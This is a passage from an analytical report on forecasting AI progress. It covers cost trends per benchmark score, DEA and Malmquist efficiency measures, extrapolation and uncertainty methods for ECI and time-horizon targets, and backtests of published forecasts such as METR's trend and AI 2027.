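The coefficient β₂ gives the yearly change in cost for a given score. On GPQA Diamond and a mock AIME, costs fell by a factor of 5 to 10 a year. The estimate for SWE-bench Verified is similar but much less certain.

With all models included, the decline was smaller by almost a factor of two. Gundlach and colleagues suggest this is because developers design many models for other goals, such as speed. The filter probably also contributes. Early models have few predecessors, so nearly all of them stay in the sample, including expensive ones. Later models stay only if they are cheaper or better than every earlier model. Costs in the filtered sample would therefore tend to fall even if new models were no better value on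 average.

To estimate how much better algorithms contributed, they used only open-weight models, whose hosts compete closely on price, and removed the effect of cheaper hardware. The remaining price decline is about a factor of 3 a year. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) quotes their figure for GPQA Diamond as 3.22, with a 90% interval from 1.54 to 6.75.

A single rate also hides large differences between levels of performance. The cost of reaching the highest range of GPQA Diamond scores fell by a factor of 31 a year, but only by a factor of 1.7 for the lowest range. These two rates would give very different forecasts of when today's best performance will become cheap.

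Meanwhile, the cost of running the best models rose by a factor of 3 to 18 a year. The price of a given score can fall while the price of the best score rises. Suppose the best model scores 60% and costs $10 to test. A year later, another model scores 60% for $1.50, which is 85% less, while the new best model scores 80% and costs $50, five times as much as the old one.

Part of the rise in record scores therefore comes from higher spending. When Gundlach and colleagues added cost to a regression of GPQA Diamond scores on time, the yearly improvement fell by about half. The drop was much smaller for the mock AIME and SWE-bench Verified. These are associations, and because newer models tend to be both better and more expensive, the regression may not correctly separate the effect of spending from that of time. Still, a customer with a fixed budget is likely to see slower improvement than the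 record scores suggest.

In *The Price of Intelligence*, Zhu finds that quality-adjusted prices fell more slowly across all models on sale from January 2025 to July 2026. Prices of existing models fell by only about 7% a year, so the decline came entirely from more capable new models. The data do not establish that the quality-adjusted price per completed task fell. The table compares the estimates as yearly factors.

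| Study | What the price buys | Models | Yearly fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lelièvre and colleagues | Input tokens from a model at least as good as Claude 3 Opus | Frontier | about 73 times |
| Erol and colleagues | A correct answer on MATH-500 | Frontier, with an expert | about 25 times |
| Erol and colleagues | A correct answer on AIME 2024 | Frontier, with an expert | about 3 times |
| Gundlach and colleagues | A benchmark run with a given score | Frontier | 5 to 10 times |
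| Zhu | Tokens, adjusted for quality | All models on sale | about 1.7 times |

The periods differ too, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of any one choice. The first figure is high partly because it starts from the most expensive way to get a certain score in April 2024 and doesn't account for the length of answers. For most users, the cost of a completed task matters more than the price of a token.

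### Constant and variable returns

Du applied DEA to 318 models on sale on 28 March 2026 through OpenRouter, a service that sells access to many developers' models. The input was the price per million tokens and the output was a quality score from 0 to 100. Only two models were on the frontier, both from Liquid at $0.01. A model on the frontier has an efficiency of 1. The average efficiency was 0.087, and Anthropic's models averaged about 0.04. Du concludes that the typical model costs 11.5 times as much as an equivalent one on the frontier.

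This result comes from assuming constant returns to scale, which means that doubling the input should double the output. With one input and one output, DEA then compares each model's points per dollar with the best in the data. Measured against a model that scores 10 at $0.01 (1,000 points per dollar), a model that scores 60 at $5 (12 points per dollar) has an efficiency of 0.012.

The comparison assumes constant returns, so it treats six copies of the first model as a model that scores 60 for $0.06. This assumption makes sense for a factory that can double its output by building a second production line, but not for a quality score. If a model can't solve a problem, buying six times as many tokens from it may not help.

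Price also varies far more than quality in these data. The most expensive model costs 15,000 times as much as the cheapest, while the highest quality score (95) is less than three times the lowest (35). The efficiency ranking is therefore close to a ranking by price. When Du changed the quality scores by up to 20%, the ranking stayed the same (rank correlation 1.000). This mainly shows that quality hardly affects the ranking, although Du presents it as evidence of robustness.

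Variable returns to scale prevent such copying by requiring the shares in a mix to add up to 1. In the example, both models would be on the frontier unless another model or a mix scored 60 for less than $5. The cheapest of Du's models with a quality score of 95 would also be on the frontier, because no mix can score higher than its best member. Du also ran a version with variable returns, and its ranking had a correlation of 0.772 with the original.

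An earlier study of language models, *Assessing Resource-Performance Trade-off of Natural Language Models using Data Envelopment Analysis* (Zhou, Zachariah and colleagues, 2022), shows the difference more directly. It used model size and training time as inputs, and average accuracy and speed as outputs. With constant returns, the frontier contained two very simple models with accuracy scores of 0.41 and 0.59. With variable returns, it also contained versions of RoBERTa and DistilRoBERTa, with scores of 0.83 and 0.82. The data were the same in both cases, but the efficiency of these two larger models rose from about 0.50 to 1.00.

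DEA with variable returns always puts the cheapest model on the frontier if no other model has the same price, however low its score. An analyst should therefore set a minimum score before running DEA, such as the lowest score at which a model is useful for the task.

### The Malmquist index

The Malmquist index uses DEA to measure productivity change between two periods. It separates movement of the frontier from changes in a producer's distance to it:

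index = efficiency change × technical change

Suppose the best model provides 1,000 points per dollar in the first year and 4,000 in the second, while a typical model improves from 100 to 300. The typical model's efficiency relative to the best model falls from 0.1 to 0.075, a change of 0.75, while the frontier moves by a factor of 4. The index is 0.75 × 4, or 3, which matches the typical model's threefold improvement. In general, the result can depend on whether it is measured against the first-year or second-year frontier, so the index takes the geometric mean of the two results.

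Du reports these values for AI models:

| Period | Efficiency change | Technical change | Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q1 2023 to Q1 2024 | 0.733 | 2.909 | 2.132 |
| Q1 2024 to Q4 2024 | 0.994 | 4.133 | 4.107 |
| Q4 2024 to Q4 2025 | 1.035 | 1.000 | 1.035 |

The middle period lasts only three quarters, so its index corresponds to a factor of about 6.6 a year. In the last period, the frontier did not move. Yet the ECI record rose by about 12 points between December 2024 and December 2025, and Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of a given score fell rapidly over much of the same period. With constant returns, the frontier moves only when a model provides more points per dollar than the best existing one. A better model at a higher price, or a good model whose price falls from $10 to $1, can leave the frontier unchanged.

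An index with variable returns could capture such improvements, but computing it requires comparing models from one period with the frontier of another. If a new model is cheaper than every old one, the comparison with the old frontier may have no solution. The same problem can arise in TFDEA when a target uses less of an input than any existing system. It is simpler to fix several budgets for each task and record the best score within each budget at every date.

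## Turning a fitted frontier into a dated forecast

Trend extrapolation forecasts a date by extending a fitted curve until it reaches a chosen score. *Quantitative Technology Forecasting*, by Tsai, Berleant and colleagues (2023), reviews the use of this method and notes that its success depends on choosing a suitable curve. Of the 327 articles they read in full, only 25 both described their data and methods clearly and checked their forecasts against data held back from the fit.

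For AI capabilities, the procedure has five steps:

1. Fix the target score and the test conditions.
2. Project the fitted curve forward.
3. Solve for the date when the curve reaches the target.
4. Add a range for the uncertainty.
5. State the conditions under which the forecast should hold.

### An ECI of 180

Suppose the target is the first publicly released model with an ECI of 180. Epoch AI sometimes revises the index, so the target needs a definition that still holds after a revision. Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, so a score of 180 is 1.5 times as far above GPT-5 as GPT-5 is above Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

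On a straight line, the waiting time is

(target − current score) / points per year

Lee gives GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, a score of 166. Reaching 180 requires another 14 points, which would take 12 months at 14 points a year or 10.5 months at 16, so the frontier should reach 180 between mid-July and early September 2027. If Astra's true score is 167, those times shorten to about 11 and 10 months. At 14 points a year, each one-point change in Astra's score moves the forecast date by 26 days.

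GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 have since overtaken GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November 2026, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026). Zvi says in *AI #195* that the two newer models are level. If a mid-November model scored about 169, it would be exactly on the trend from GPT-6 Astra, and the forecast date would not change. Each point above or below 169 would move the date by 26 days.

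An analyst can also forecast from the fitted line instead of the latest record. The line through the 13 record-setting reasoning models in Epoch AI's data reaches 180 in mid-September 2027, about two weeks later than the forecast that starts from Astra. The choice mattered more in April 2026, when starting from GPT-5.5 Pro instead of the line would have made the forecast date six weeks earlier.

### A tenfold longer time horizon

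For a quantity that doubles at a steady pace, the waiting time is

doubling time × log₂(target / current value)

A tenfold increase takes log₂ 10, or 3.32, doublings. Claude Opus 4.6 had a time horizon of 12 hours in February 2026. The last column of the table gives the projected date for a time horizon of 120 hours, counting from that point.

| Doubling time | Basis | Wait for a tenfold increase | Date for 120 hours |
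|---|---|---|---|
| 89 days | METR's trend since 2024 | 296 days | November 2026 |
| 131 days | METR's trend since 2023 | 435 days | April 2027 |
| 207 days | A long-run pace of about seven months | 688 days | December 2027 |

The longest wait based on the doubling times is 2.3 times the shortest, while the two waits for an ECI of 180 differ by only 14%. Each wait is a distance divided by a speed, so the waits differ by the same factor as the speeds. Both ECI speeds describe progress since 2024, whereas the doubling times come from different periods, including years when progress was slower.

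The ECI forecast is just as uncertain if it includes those years. At 6 points a year, the pace of non-reasoning models, a score of 180 is 28 months away. The range then becomes 10.5 to 28 months, a factor of 2.7. The narrow ECI range therefore comes from assuming that the faster pace will last, and does not show that the ECI is easier to forecast.

As a rough check, Ho and colleagues' formula linking ability to the time horizon implies that a tenfold longer horizon requires 0.62 more units of ability. At their estimated pace of about 0.6 units a year, that would take about 380 days, which falls between the values in the first two rows of the table.

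A forecast should also specify its test conditions. For example, METR's Time Horizon 1.1 suite has a 16-hour limit, so it could not show that a model had reached the 120-hour target. The forecast has to specify a suite with enough long tasks, and an analyst would have to check that the 12-hour starting value also holds on that suite.

### Uncertainty about the line and about the next model

An analyst may be uncertain about where the line is, and also about how far from it the next model will be. The usual regression formulas for the two ranges are

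line: ± t·s·√(1/n + (x − x̄)² / S)

new record-setter: ± t·s·√(1 + 1/n + (x − x̄)² / S)

In this formula, n is the number of models, x is the date the forecast is for, x̄ is the models' average release date, and S is the sum of the release dates' squared distances from that average. Here s is the typical residual, and t is a multiplier that depends on n and the chosen probability.

For Epoch AI's 13 record-setters, s is 1.15 points, S is 3.39 and the average date is early September 2025. The multiplier for a 90% range is 1.80. On 1 January 2027, the line is at 170.0 ± 1.6, and a new record-setter should score 170.0 ± 2.6. Epoch AI's own range for that date, 166 to 176, is wider, probably because its resampling also accounts for errors in the scores.

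The same formulas give ranges of dates. The line should cross 180 between late July and late November 2027. The prediction interval for a new record-setter includes 180 from early July to mid-December.

With more data, the uncertainty range for the fitted line shrinks towards zero, but the prediction interval for a new model can't become narrower than the scatter of individual models around the line. If a forecast gives only the range for the line, new models will therefore fall outside it more often than the stated probability suggests.

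Both formulas assume that future models will scatter around the same straight line, so if one model scores 3 points above the line, the next should be back near it. That assumption may be wrong if the high score came from a discovery that other developers can also use.

### A random walk with drift

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, drop the fixed line. They assume that each year's change is a constant drift plus a random shock:

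yₜ = yₜ₋₁ + μ + nₜ

In their study, y is the logarithm of a technology's cost, μ is the drift and n is a shock with standard deviation K. The shocks accumulate, so a shock in one year permanently changes the starting point for later years. The forecast for h years ahead is the latest value of y plus h times the average past yearly change in y. With m yearly changes, that average is the last value minus the first, divided by m.

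The forecast can be wrong for two reasons. New shocks arrive in each of the h years, which contributes hK² to the variance of the error. The estimated drift is also imprecise, with a variance of K²/m. The forecast multiplies the drift by h, so its error contributes h²K²/m. Together they give

error variance = K²(h + h²/m)

The slope error is the smaller part up to m years ahead and the larger part beyond that.

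The formula works equally well with quarterly data. The best ECI scores in the six quarters from the start of 2025 to mid-2026 were 144.6, 147.5, 150.0, 155.1, 158.6 and 162.5. The five changes average 3.58 points, and their standard deviation K is 1.0. With only five changes, K is uncertain, so the 90% ranges use a multiplier of 2.13 from Student's t distribution instead of the normal distribution's 1.64.

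| Quarters ahead | Quarter | Forecast | Variance from new shocks | Variance from slope error | 90% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Q3 2026 | 166.1 | 1.0 | 0.2 | 163.7–168.4 |
| 5 | Q3 2027 | 180.4 | 5.1 | 5.1 | 173.6–187.2 |
| 10 | Q4 2028 | 198.3 | 10.1 | 20.2 | 186.6–210.0 |

The forecast for the third quarter of 2027 is almost the same as the regression's, but its range is about twice as wide. Its standard deviation is 3.2 points, compared with 1.7 for a new record-setter around the regression line.

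The random walk may overstate the uncertainty here, because it treats errors in the scores as lasting shocks. If one quarter's best score is a point too high, the change into that quarter is a point too large and the next change is a point too small. Both errors raise K, although the frontier has not moved. The regression probably understates the uncertainty, since at least some advances last. The true uncertainty is likely between the two estimates.

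### The test on past technologies

Farmer and Lafond tested their formula on the costs of 53 technologies, including transistors, solar panels, many chemicals and milk. For each possible date in the past, they estimated the drift from the previous five yearly changes and forecast the cost up to 20 years ahead. This produced 6,391 forecasts.

The squared errors grew with h much as the formula predicts, but they were about twice the predicted size. Farmer and Lafond attribute the excess to correlation between successive changes. In their extended model, a share θ of each year's shock carries over into the next year's change, so good years tend to follow good years. Setting θ to 0.63 reproduces the errors well at almost every distance.

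However, they chose a θ of 0.63 to match those same errors. Averaging the estimates for individual technologies gave 0.25, which a statistical test rejected. The study is therefore good evidence of how quickly errors grow, but weaker evidence of why they were so large. With θ at 0.63, the range for the ECI in the third quarter of 2027 widens to about 172 to 189.

The choice of technologies also favours the method. Farmer and Lafond began with 66 technologies and removed 13, including nuclear electricity, because their costs had not fallen significantly over the whole period. A forecaster at the time would not have known which to leave out. However, Farmer and Lafond report that their basic results do not depend on which data they include.

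Forecasts improved with more years of data, up to the 16 years tested, by about as much as expected if the trends were stable. This favors fitting the longest possible series. But there is evidence that the ECI has risen faster since 2024, so its older data may follow a different trend. Using only the recent data avoids this problem but makes m small, which increases the slope error.

Technologies whose costs fell faster were also less predictable. For transistors, the natural logarithm of cost fell by 0.50 a year, with a standard deviation of 0.24. For DNA sequencing, the fastest in the sample, it fell by 0.84, with a standard deviation of 0.83. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the cost of reaching a given AI benchmark score falls by a factor of at least 5 a year, which is a drop of at least 1.6 in the logarithm. If the pattern holds for AI, its costs should be harder to forecast than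 those of any technology in the sample.

Farmer and Lafond, for example, forecast the price of solar panels, which was $0.82 per watt in 2013. Over 33 yearly changes, the price had fallen by an average of about 10% a year, with a K of 0.15. Extending this trend to 2030 gives a median price of about $0.15 per watt. Even with 33 years of data on a steady trend, they put the probability that the price would be higher in 2030 than in 2013 at about 5%.

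Adding a second forecasting method might not reveal the errors of the first. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) compares forecasts based on time with forecasts from Wright's law, which relates cost to cumulative production. In the vast majority of cases, the errors of the two methods had the same sign and a similar size. An AI forecast based on dates could likewise agree with one based on computing power even when both are wrong.

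### Releases come in steps

A fitted line crosses 180 on a particular day, but the record can reach 180 only when a developer releases a model. The gaps between the 13 record-setting models in Epoch AI's data range from 16 to 104 days and average 53. The gains in the record range from 0.3 to 6.0 points.

A small change in the target can therefore move the actual date a long way. GPT-5 scored exactly 150 on 7 August 2025, but no model reached 151 until Gemini 3 Pro on 18 November. Raising the target from 150 to 151 moves the date predicted by the fitted line by 26 days, but the date a model actually reached the target by 103 days.

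The record reached a given score about 27 days after the fitted line did, on average, across all the scores between the first record-setter's and the last's. A similar delay would move the forecast date for a score of 180 from mid-September to mid-October 2027. The delay would be longer if developers held back their best models.

### A date for a score and a score for a date

The same fitted curve can forecast when a model will score 180 or what the best score will be at the end of 2027, but the two forecasts have different kinds of uncertainty. If the pace is 14 points a year, give or take 4, the score after a year is uncertain by 4 points in either direction. Gaining 14 points takes 12 months at the central pace, 9 months at 18 points a year and 17 months at 10 points a year. The range of forecast dates therefore extends further after the central date than before it, even when the range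 of paces is symmetrical.

There is also some chance that no model ever reaches the target, in which case an average date does not exist. It is better to report the median and a few other percentiles.

A forecast of scores can still supply the probabilities for dates. A record cannot fall, so

P(target reached by date t) = P(record at date t is at least the target)

Under the quarterly random walk, the record has a 15% chance of reaching 180 by the end of June 2027, a 55% chance by the end of September and an 83% chance by the end of December. With θ at 0.63, the June probability rises to about 20% and the December probability falls to about 78%.

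A complete forecast might read: "If ECI records keep rising as they have since 2024, a publicly released model will most likely reach 180 in September or October 2027, with a 20% chance by the end of June and a 78% chance by the end of the year. This assumes that developers keep releasing their best models at the same pace and that Epoch AI can still measure differences at that level." Those probabilities don't include the chance that an assumption fails, so a forecaster who wants an unconditional probability has to estimate that chance separately and widen the range.

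### From time horizons to an automated coder

Many forecasts are about an event, such as the automation of a job, rather than a score. To make one, an analyst has to decide which score corresponds to the event. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) does this for the "automated coder", an AI that could replace the entire coding staff of a company developing advanced AI.

The method begins by extending METR's exponential trend and guessing how long a time horizon an automated coder would need. The model then makes three changes to the simple extrapolation:

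- Computing power, staff and other inputs to AI research may grow more slowly in future, which would bend the trend downwards.
- AI may increasingly speed up AI research, which would bend it upwards.
- Each doubling of the time horizon may be easier or harder than the last, even without the other two effects.

The horizon therefore depends on research inputs and how productively developers use them, not directly on the date. The AI Futures Project runs many simulations with different parameter values to get a range of dates. It says data support only some of these values and the rest are intuitive guesses.

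The required horizon is one of the guesses. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the model's authors, asks whether an 80% time horizon of one month would be enough, or whether it would need to be 100 years. The table shows how much this choice affects the forecast in a simplified version of the model without the first two changes. This version starts from an 80% horizon of 1 hour 11 minutes, roughly that of Claude Opus 4.6, and its first doubling takes four months. It counts a month as 167 working hours and a year as 2,000.

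| Time for each doubling | Wait for a one-month horizon | Wait for a 100-year horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 10% less than the last | 21 months | 34 months |
| The same as the last | 29 months | 69 months |
| 10% more than the last | 39 months | 169 months |

The shape of the curve matters more when the target is further away. In the first row, growth is superexponential because each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. The first doubling takes 4 months, so all the doubling times add up to 4 / (1 − 0.9), or 40 months, after which the horizon would be infinite.

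Kokotajlo prefers a superexponential curve. With his other parameters unchanged, switching to an exponential delays his forecast date for the automated coder by five years, to 2034. An exponential with the recent doubling time of about four months gives 2030. He doubts that the other parameters should stay the same, because a different growth rate might also change what a given horizon means.

METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) criticises this sensitivity. The AI Futures Model has 33 parameters, compared with 8 in METR's alternative. Changing only the parameter that controls whether doublings get easier can move the forecast date for the automated coder from 2028 to 2049. METR accepts that a complicated process may need a detailed model, but warns that such models are more prone to overfitting and more sensitive to their assumptions.

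The AI Futures Project had already explained that it uses the steeper curve because it expects AI eventually to outperform people on tasks of every length, at which point the time horizon would be infinite. An exponential curve never becomes infinite, so growth would have to be faster than exponential at some point. It acknowledges that this argument depends on how one interprets the time horizon, and lets users choose an exponential or slower curve.

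This argument is about the end of the curve and is little help in predicting the next few doublings. Growth could stay exponential for years before it steepens, and a forecast of when an automated coder will arrive depends on when the steepening starts. Kokotajlo himself doubts that the recent acceleration is the start of it. Progress on other benchmarks sped up too, even though nobody expects their scores to become infinite, and he thinks a temporary surge in reinforcement learning could plausibly explain both accelerations.

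Changes to the model itself have also moved its dates by years. With median parameters, the AI Futures Project's earlier model predicted a superhuman coder, a more demanding milestone, in January 2027, and the new one predicts it in December 2031. About two of the five years come from the new model having AI speed up research less before that point, partly because the old model had a bug and left out diminishing returns. Revised parameters, slower growth in inputs and the need for computing power to run experiments each add about a year. The AI Futures Project says these improvements changed its views more than new evidence did.

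Simulations cannot account for mistakes that the modellers have not noticed, so the authors also adjust the results by judgement. Eli Lifland, another author, moved his median date from late 2030 to mid-2032 to allow for unknown errors and possible shortages of training data. His final distribution is heavily skewed towards later dates, with a 10% chance of a date before mid-2027 and a 10% chance of one after 2085.

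Kokotajlo would rather extrapolate the speed-up that AI gives programmers than METR's time-horizon trend, if researchers had measured that speed-up every six months for several years. Forecasters would still have to judge how large a speed-up amounts to full automation, but he considers it a better guide than any particular time horizon. For now, he regards METR's trend as the best single source of evidence but is nervous about relying on it so heavily. A rule of thumb in the AI Futures Project's notes is that a trend will probably last about as long as it has lasted so far. By that rule, the faster ECI trend, which began in 2024, would probably last roughly two more years.

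## Checking frontier forecasts against what happened

A backtest fits a forecasting method to data up to a past date and compares its forecasts with what followed. Forecasters have also published AI forecasts for specific dates, several of which have passed. Extrapolating recent trends has worked fairly well since 2024 and has been too low more often than too high, but there have been few independent tests.

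### Setting up a fair backtest

A fair backtest has five steps:

1. Use only the data that existed on the start date, with the scores as they stood then.
2. Measure later models on the version of the test that the forecast was about.
3. Repeat the forecast from several start dates.
4. Compare it with naive rules, such as no change or the same gain as in the previous period.
5. Score both the size of the errors and how often the outcome falls within the stated range.

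The table applies steps 3 and 4 to the best ECI score in each quarter. Each forecast is for one quarter ahead. The "average gain" rule adds the average quarterly gain since the first quarter of 2025.

| Quarter | Actual | Average gain | Same gain as last quarter | No change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q3 2025 | 150.0 | 150.4 | 150.4 | 147.5 |
| Q4 2025 | 155.1 | 152.7 | 152.5 | 150.0 |
| Q1 2026 | 158.6 | 158.6 | 160.2 | 155.1 |
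| Q2 2026 | 162.5 | 162.1 | 162.1 | 158.6 |
| Mean absolute error | | 0.8 | 1.3 | 3.8 |

The average-gain rule also predicted almost exactly the 166 that Lee reported for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. A rule that predicts no change is easy to beat when the record keeps rising, so it is more informative to compare forecasts with a rule that predicts a repeated gain.

This backtest fails step 1, because all the scores come from the September 2026 edition of the index. In the December 2025 edition, Gemini 3 Pro scored about 154, a point higher than it does now. That revision is larger than the best rule's average error.

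Coverage, the share of outcomes inside the stated ranges, rewards forecasters for giving very wide ranges. The interval score corrects for this by adding a penalty for width. For a range from l to u with a stated probability of 1 − α, it is

(u − l) + (2/α) × distance of the outcome from the range

Lower scores are better. Suppose the outcome is 82 and each range has a stated probability of 80%. A range of 70 to 90 scores 20, and a range of 0 to 100 scores 100. A range of 70 to 75 misses by 7 points and scores 5 + 10 × 7, or 75.

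### Agent benchmarks in early 2026

In *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (February 2025), Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues forecast scores for January 2026 on three tests of AI agents. They first fitted a straight line to frontier models' Elo ratings over time, using ratings from Chatbot Arena, a website where users choose the better of two models' answers. They then fitted a logistic curve that converts an Elo rating into a benchmark score, using all the models they had, not only those on the frontier.

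They first backtested six methods on 38 models, which they sorted by release date into four groups. They fitted each method to the first group and tested it on the second, then fitted it to the first two and tested it on the third, and so on. Predicting Elo from the date and then scores from Elo gave a typical error of 9.5 percentage points for frontier models, compared with 12.5 for predicting scores directly from the date. Using the benchmarks' main component instead of Elo gave a slightly smaller error of 8.2 points, but fewer frontier models had the necessary scores. Some of the test periods lasted only two months, so the backtest provides little evidence about forecasts a year ahead.

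A survey asked people to forecast the same three benchmarks for the end of 2025, so extrapolation can be compared with judgement. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* describes the 421 participants as mostly junior AI professionals who expected rapid progress. Where Pimpale and colleagues made two forecasts, the table uses the higher, because that one predicts the best publicly reported score.

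| Benchmark | Score at the start | Extrapolation | Survey median | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 55.0% (71.7% with o3) | 87% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity competitions) | 35% | 66% | 62% | 82% |
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research) | 0.60 (0.61 with o3) | 0.73 | 1.1 | 1.13 |

The extrapolation was slightly closer on the first two benchmarks, and the survey was much closer on the third. On RE-Bench, a score of 1 matches human experts. Pimpale and colleagues had RE-Bench scores for only eight models, and METR had produced them with little effort to get the best out of each model. They warned that their forecast might be too low because of this and because they had not allowed for reasoning models. The outcome of 1.13 comes from Gemini 3 Pro on five of the seven tasks, so it is not perfectly comparable with the forecast.

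Both sets of forecasts beat the no-change rule on all three benchmarks. The survey also covered FrontierMath and OSWorld, a test of computer use. On the four benchmarks scored in percentages, its median forecasts missed by 10 points on average, whereas the no-change rule would have missed by 30, even starting from o3's scores. But OSWorld's maintainers changed most of its tasks in July 2025, so its starting score and outcome come from different versions of the test.

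Participants could also give 80% ranges. The share of ranges that contained the outcome was 87% for SWE-bench Verified and RE-Bench, 86% for OSWorld, 77% for FrontierMath and 70% for Cybench. The average, 81%, is close to the intended 80%, but 130 people answering the same question do not provide 130 independent tests of calibration. If Cybench scores had risen a little faster, most of the ranges for that benchmark would have missed. Only 58% of the ranges for the combined revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI contained the outcome, which was almost twice the median forecast. Planned Obsolescence, a blog by one of the participants, reports that her own forecasts were also somewhat too high on benchmarks and much too low on revenue.

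Pimpale and colleagues also forecast that a model would reach a RE-Bench score of 1 around December 2026, with a 95% range from August 2025 to May 2033. A model passed that score about a year before the central date. The forecast range still included the actual date because it spanned almost eight years.

Their forecast date for reaching 90% on SWE-bench Verified, around March 2026, is harder to judge. OpenAI's audit implies that at least 82 of the 500 problems have tests that reject some correct solutions. A model that solved every problem could therefore score as low as 84%, while one that had seen the answers in training could score above 90%.

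### METR's trend

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, published by METR in March 2025, reported that the time horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019 and may have sped up in 2024 to doubling every four months. The table extends both trends from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025 and had a horizon of 59 minutes.

| Model | Release | Seven-month doubling | Four-month doubling | Measured |
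|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 1.7 hours | 2.5 hours | 2.3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 2.4 hours | 4.7 hours | 4.8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 3.0 hours | 7.0 hours | 12.0 hours |

The first two measurements use the original task suite. AXRP's *47* (2026), a podcast interview with METR's David Rein, gives the figure for Opus 4.5. On the original suite, the four-month trend was accurate to within about 10%, while the seven-month trend was already too low by half for Opus 4.5. METR measured Opus 4.6 only on the newer suite. Without the public tasks, its horizon falls to 7.2 hours, almost exactly on the four-month trend, so whether it beat the forecast depends on those tasks, which are about 15% of the suite.

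A naive forecast that repeated the previous year's growth would also have done better than the long-run trend. The best horizon was about 8.5 minutes in early 2024, and it grew by a factor of 6.9 over the following year. Another year of growth at that rate gives 6.8 hours for February 2026, more than twice the forecast from the seven-month doubling trend.

The choice of suite matters as much as the choice of trend. In August 2025, *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (ryan_greenblatt, 2025) put that year's doubling time at about 135 days. Extending this trend from GPT-5 to the release of Opus 4.6 gives a forecast horizon of 5.8 hours when starting from GPT-5's original horizon and 9.1 hours when starting from its horizon on the newer suite.

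The four-month trend could have failed. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) re-estimated the horizons of 26 models, using a flexible curve to relate task difficulty to the logarithm of human time where METR had used a straight line. Tasks that take humans 30 minutes were hardly more difficult for AI than two-minute tasks. Raising a model's horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. The best models passed through most of the easy range between 2023 and early 2025, so an analyst could reasonably have expected growth to slow afterwards.

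In the November 2026 results from Kinniment and colleagues, some capabilities were still improving exponentially, according to Newsroom America.

OpenAI's data on its own research tasks allow a rough check outside METR's suite. OpenAI estimates that its agents completed 23% of two-to-four-hour tasks and 13% of four-to-eight-hour tasks in March 2026, and 46% and 35% in October. A logistic curve through each month's two rates puts the 50% horizon at about 51 minutes in March and 2.2 hours in October, which means it doubled about every five months. That is close to METR's pace, though the horizons are much shorter than METR's.

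The same curves put the 80% horizon at 13 minutes in March and 16 in October, so it hardly grew. This may explain why Naam finds that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew far more slowly from June to October than extrapolations of METR's chart predict. Neither calculation is precise, because the 80% figures lie far below the task lengths in the data and OpenAI's staff may have given agents different work as the models improved.

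### The forecasts from the ECI's method

Ho and colleagues tested their method by extending the frontier from September 2024, just before the first reasoning models. They report that they deliberately chose the least favourable date and that the forecast slightly underestimated progress over the following year. A rough version of the same test on the ECI scale gives a larger error. Extending the old pace of 8 points a year from Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score of 130 gives 139 in August 2025, when GPT-5 scored 150. The 11-point shortfall equals about nine months of progress at the newer pace.

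Their forecast from late 2025 has done better so far. They estimated a pace of 0.55 units a year, with a 95% range of 0.45 to 0.67. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 are 0.84 units apart on their scale and 20 points apart on the ECI, so the forecast corresponds to about 13 ECI points a year, with a range of 11 to 16. From GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra, the record rose by about 15 points a year, which is within that range. The conversion is approximate because Epoch AI has since changed how it calculates the index.

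The full forecast, an ability of about 4.4 units by October 2028, is not due yet. Ho and colleagues translate it into a time horizon of 17 weeks, with a range of 2.6 to 30 weeks. Their published formula gives about 1,900 hours for 4.4 units, which is 11 weeks of 168 hours or 48 weeks of 40 hours, and neither matches 17 weeks. Nobody can score the time-horizon forecast until Ho and colleagues define a week.

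### The expert panel

The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys AI experts, members of the public and superforecasters (people with excellent forecasting records). Between 20 April and 11 May 2026, it asked them to predict the longest 80% time horizon any model would reach by the end of the year. The longest at the time was 1.5 hours. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports median forecasts of 3.4 hours for experts, 3.5 for superforecasters and 3 for the public.

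On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3 hours 6 minutes for Claude Mythos Preview. A result only 10% higher would exceed the experts' median forecast, and more than seven months of the year remained. The final answer depends on METR's results at the end of the year.

Starting from 1.5 hours on the day the survey opened, a time horizon that doubles every four months reaches 6.4 hours by the end of December, and one that doubles every seven months reaches 3.4 hours. The median expert's forecast matched the seven-month doubling, which is METR's long-run trend and had been too low for more than a year.

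The gap is wider for an 80% horizon of eight hours. The median expert expected it by 2030, the median superforecaster by 2028 and the median member of the public by 2037. From the same starting point, the two trends reach eight hours in February and September 2027. The experts' two medians imply that the horizon would take more than two years to double after 2026, a much sharper slowdown than any in METR's data.

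An earlier wave of the panel covered AI research and included LiveCodeBench Pro, a benchmark of competitive programming problems. The Institute's report on that wave, *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, concludes that recent benchmark results suggest the median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

### AI 2027

While some forecasts were too low, *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, predicted faster progress than occurred that year. The project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) compares the actual pace with the predicted one for each measure and finds that overall progress was about 65% as fast as predicted. In July 2026, the project revised this to about 75%.

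The percentage depends on how one averages. The project averaged over categories of prediction, because 7 of the 15 individual predictions were about computing power. Averaging over the individual predictions instead gives 75%, and their median is 84%.

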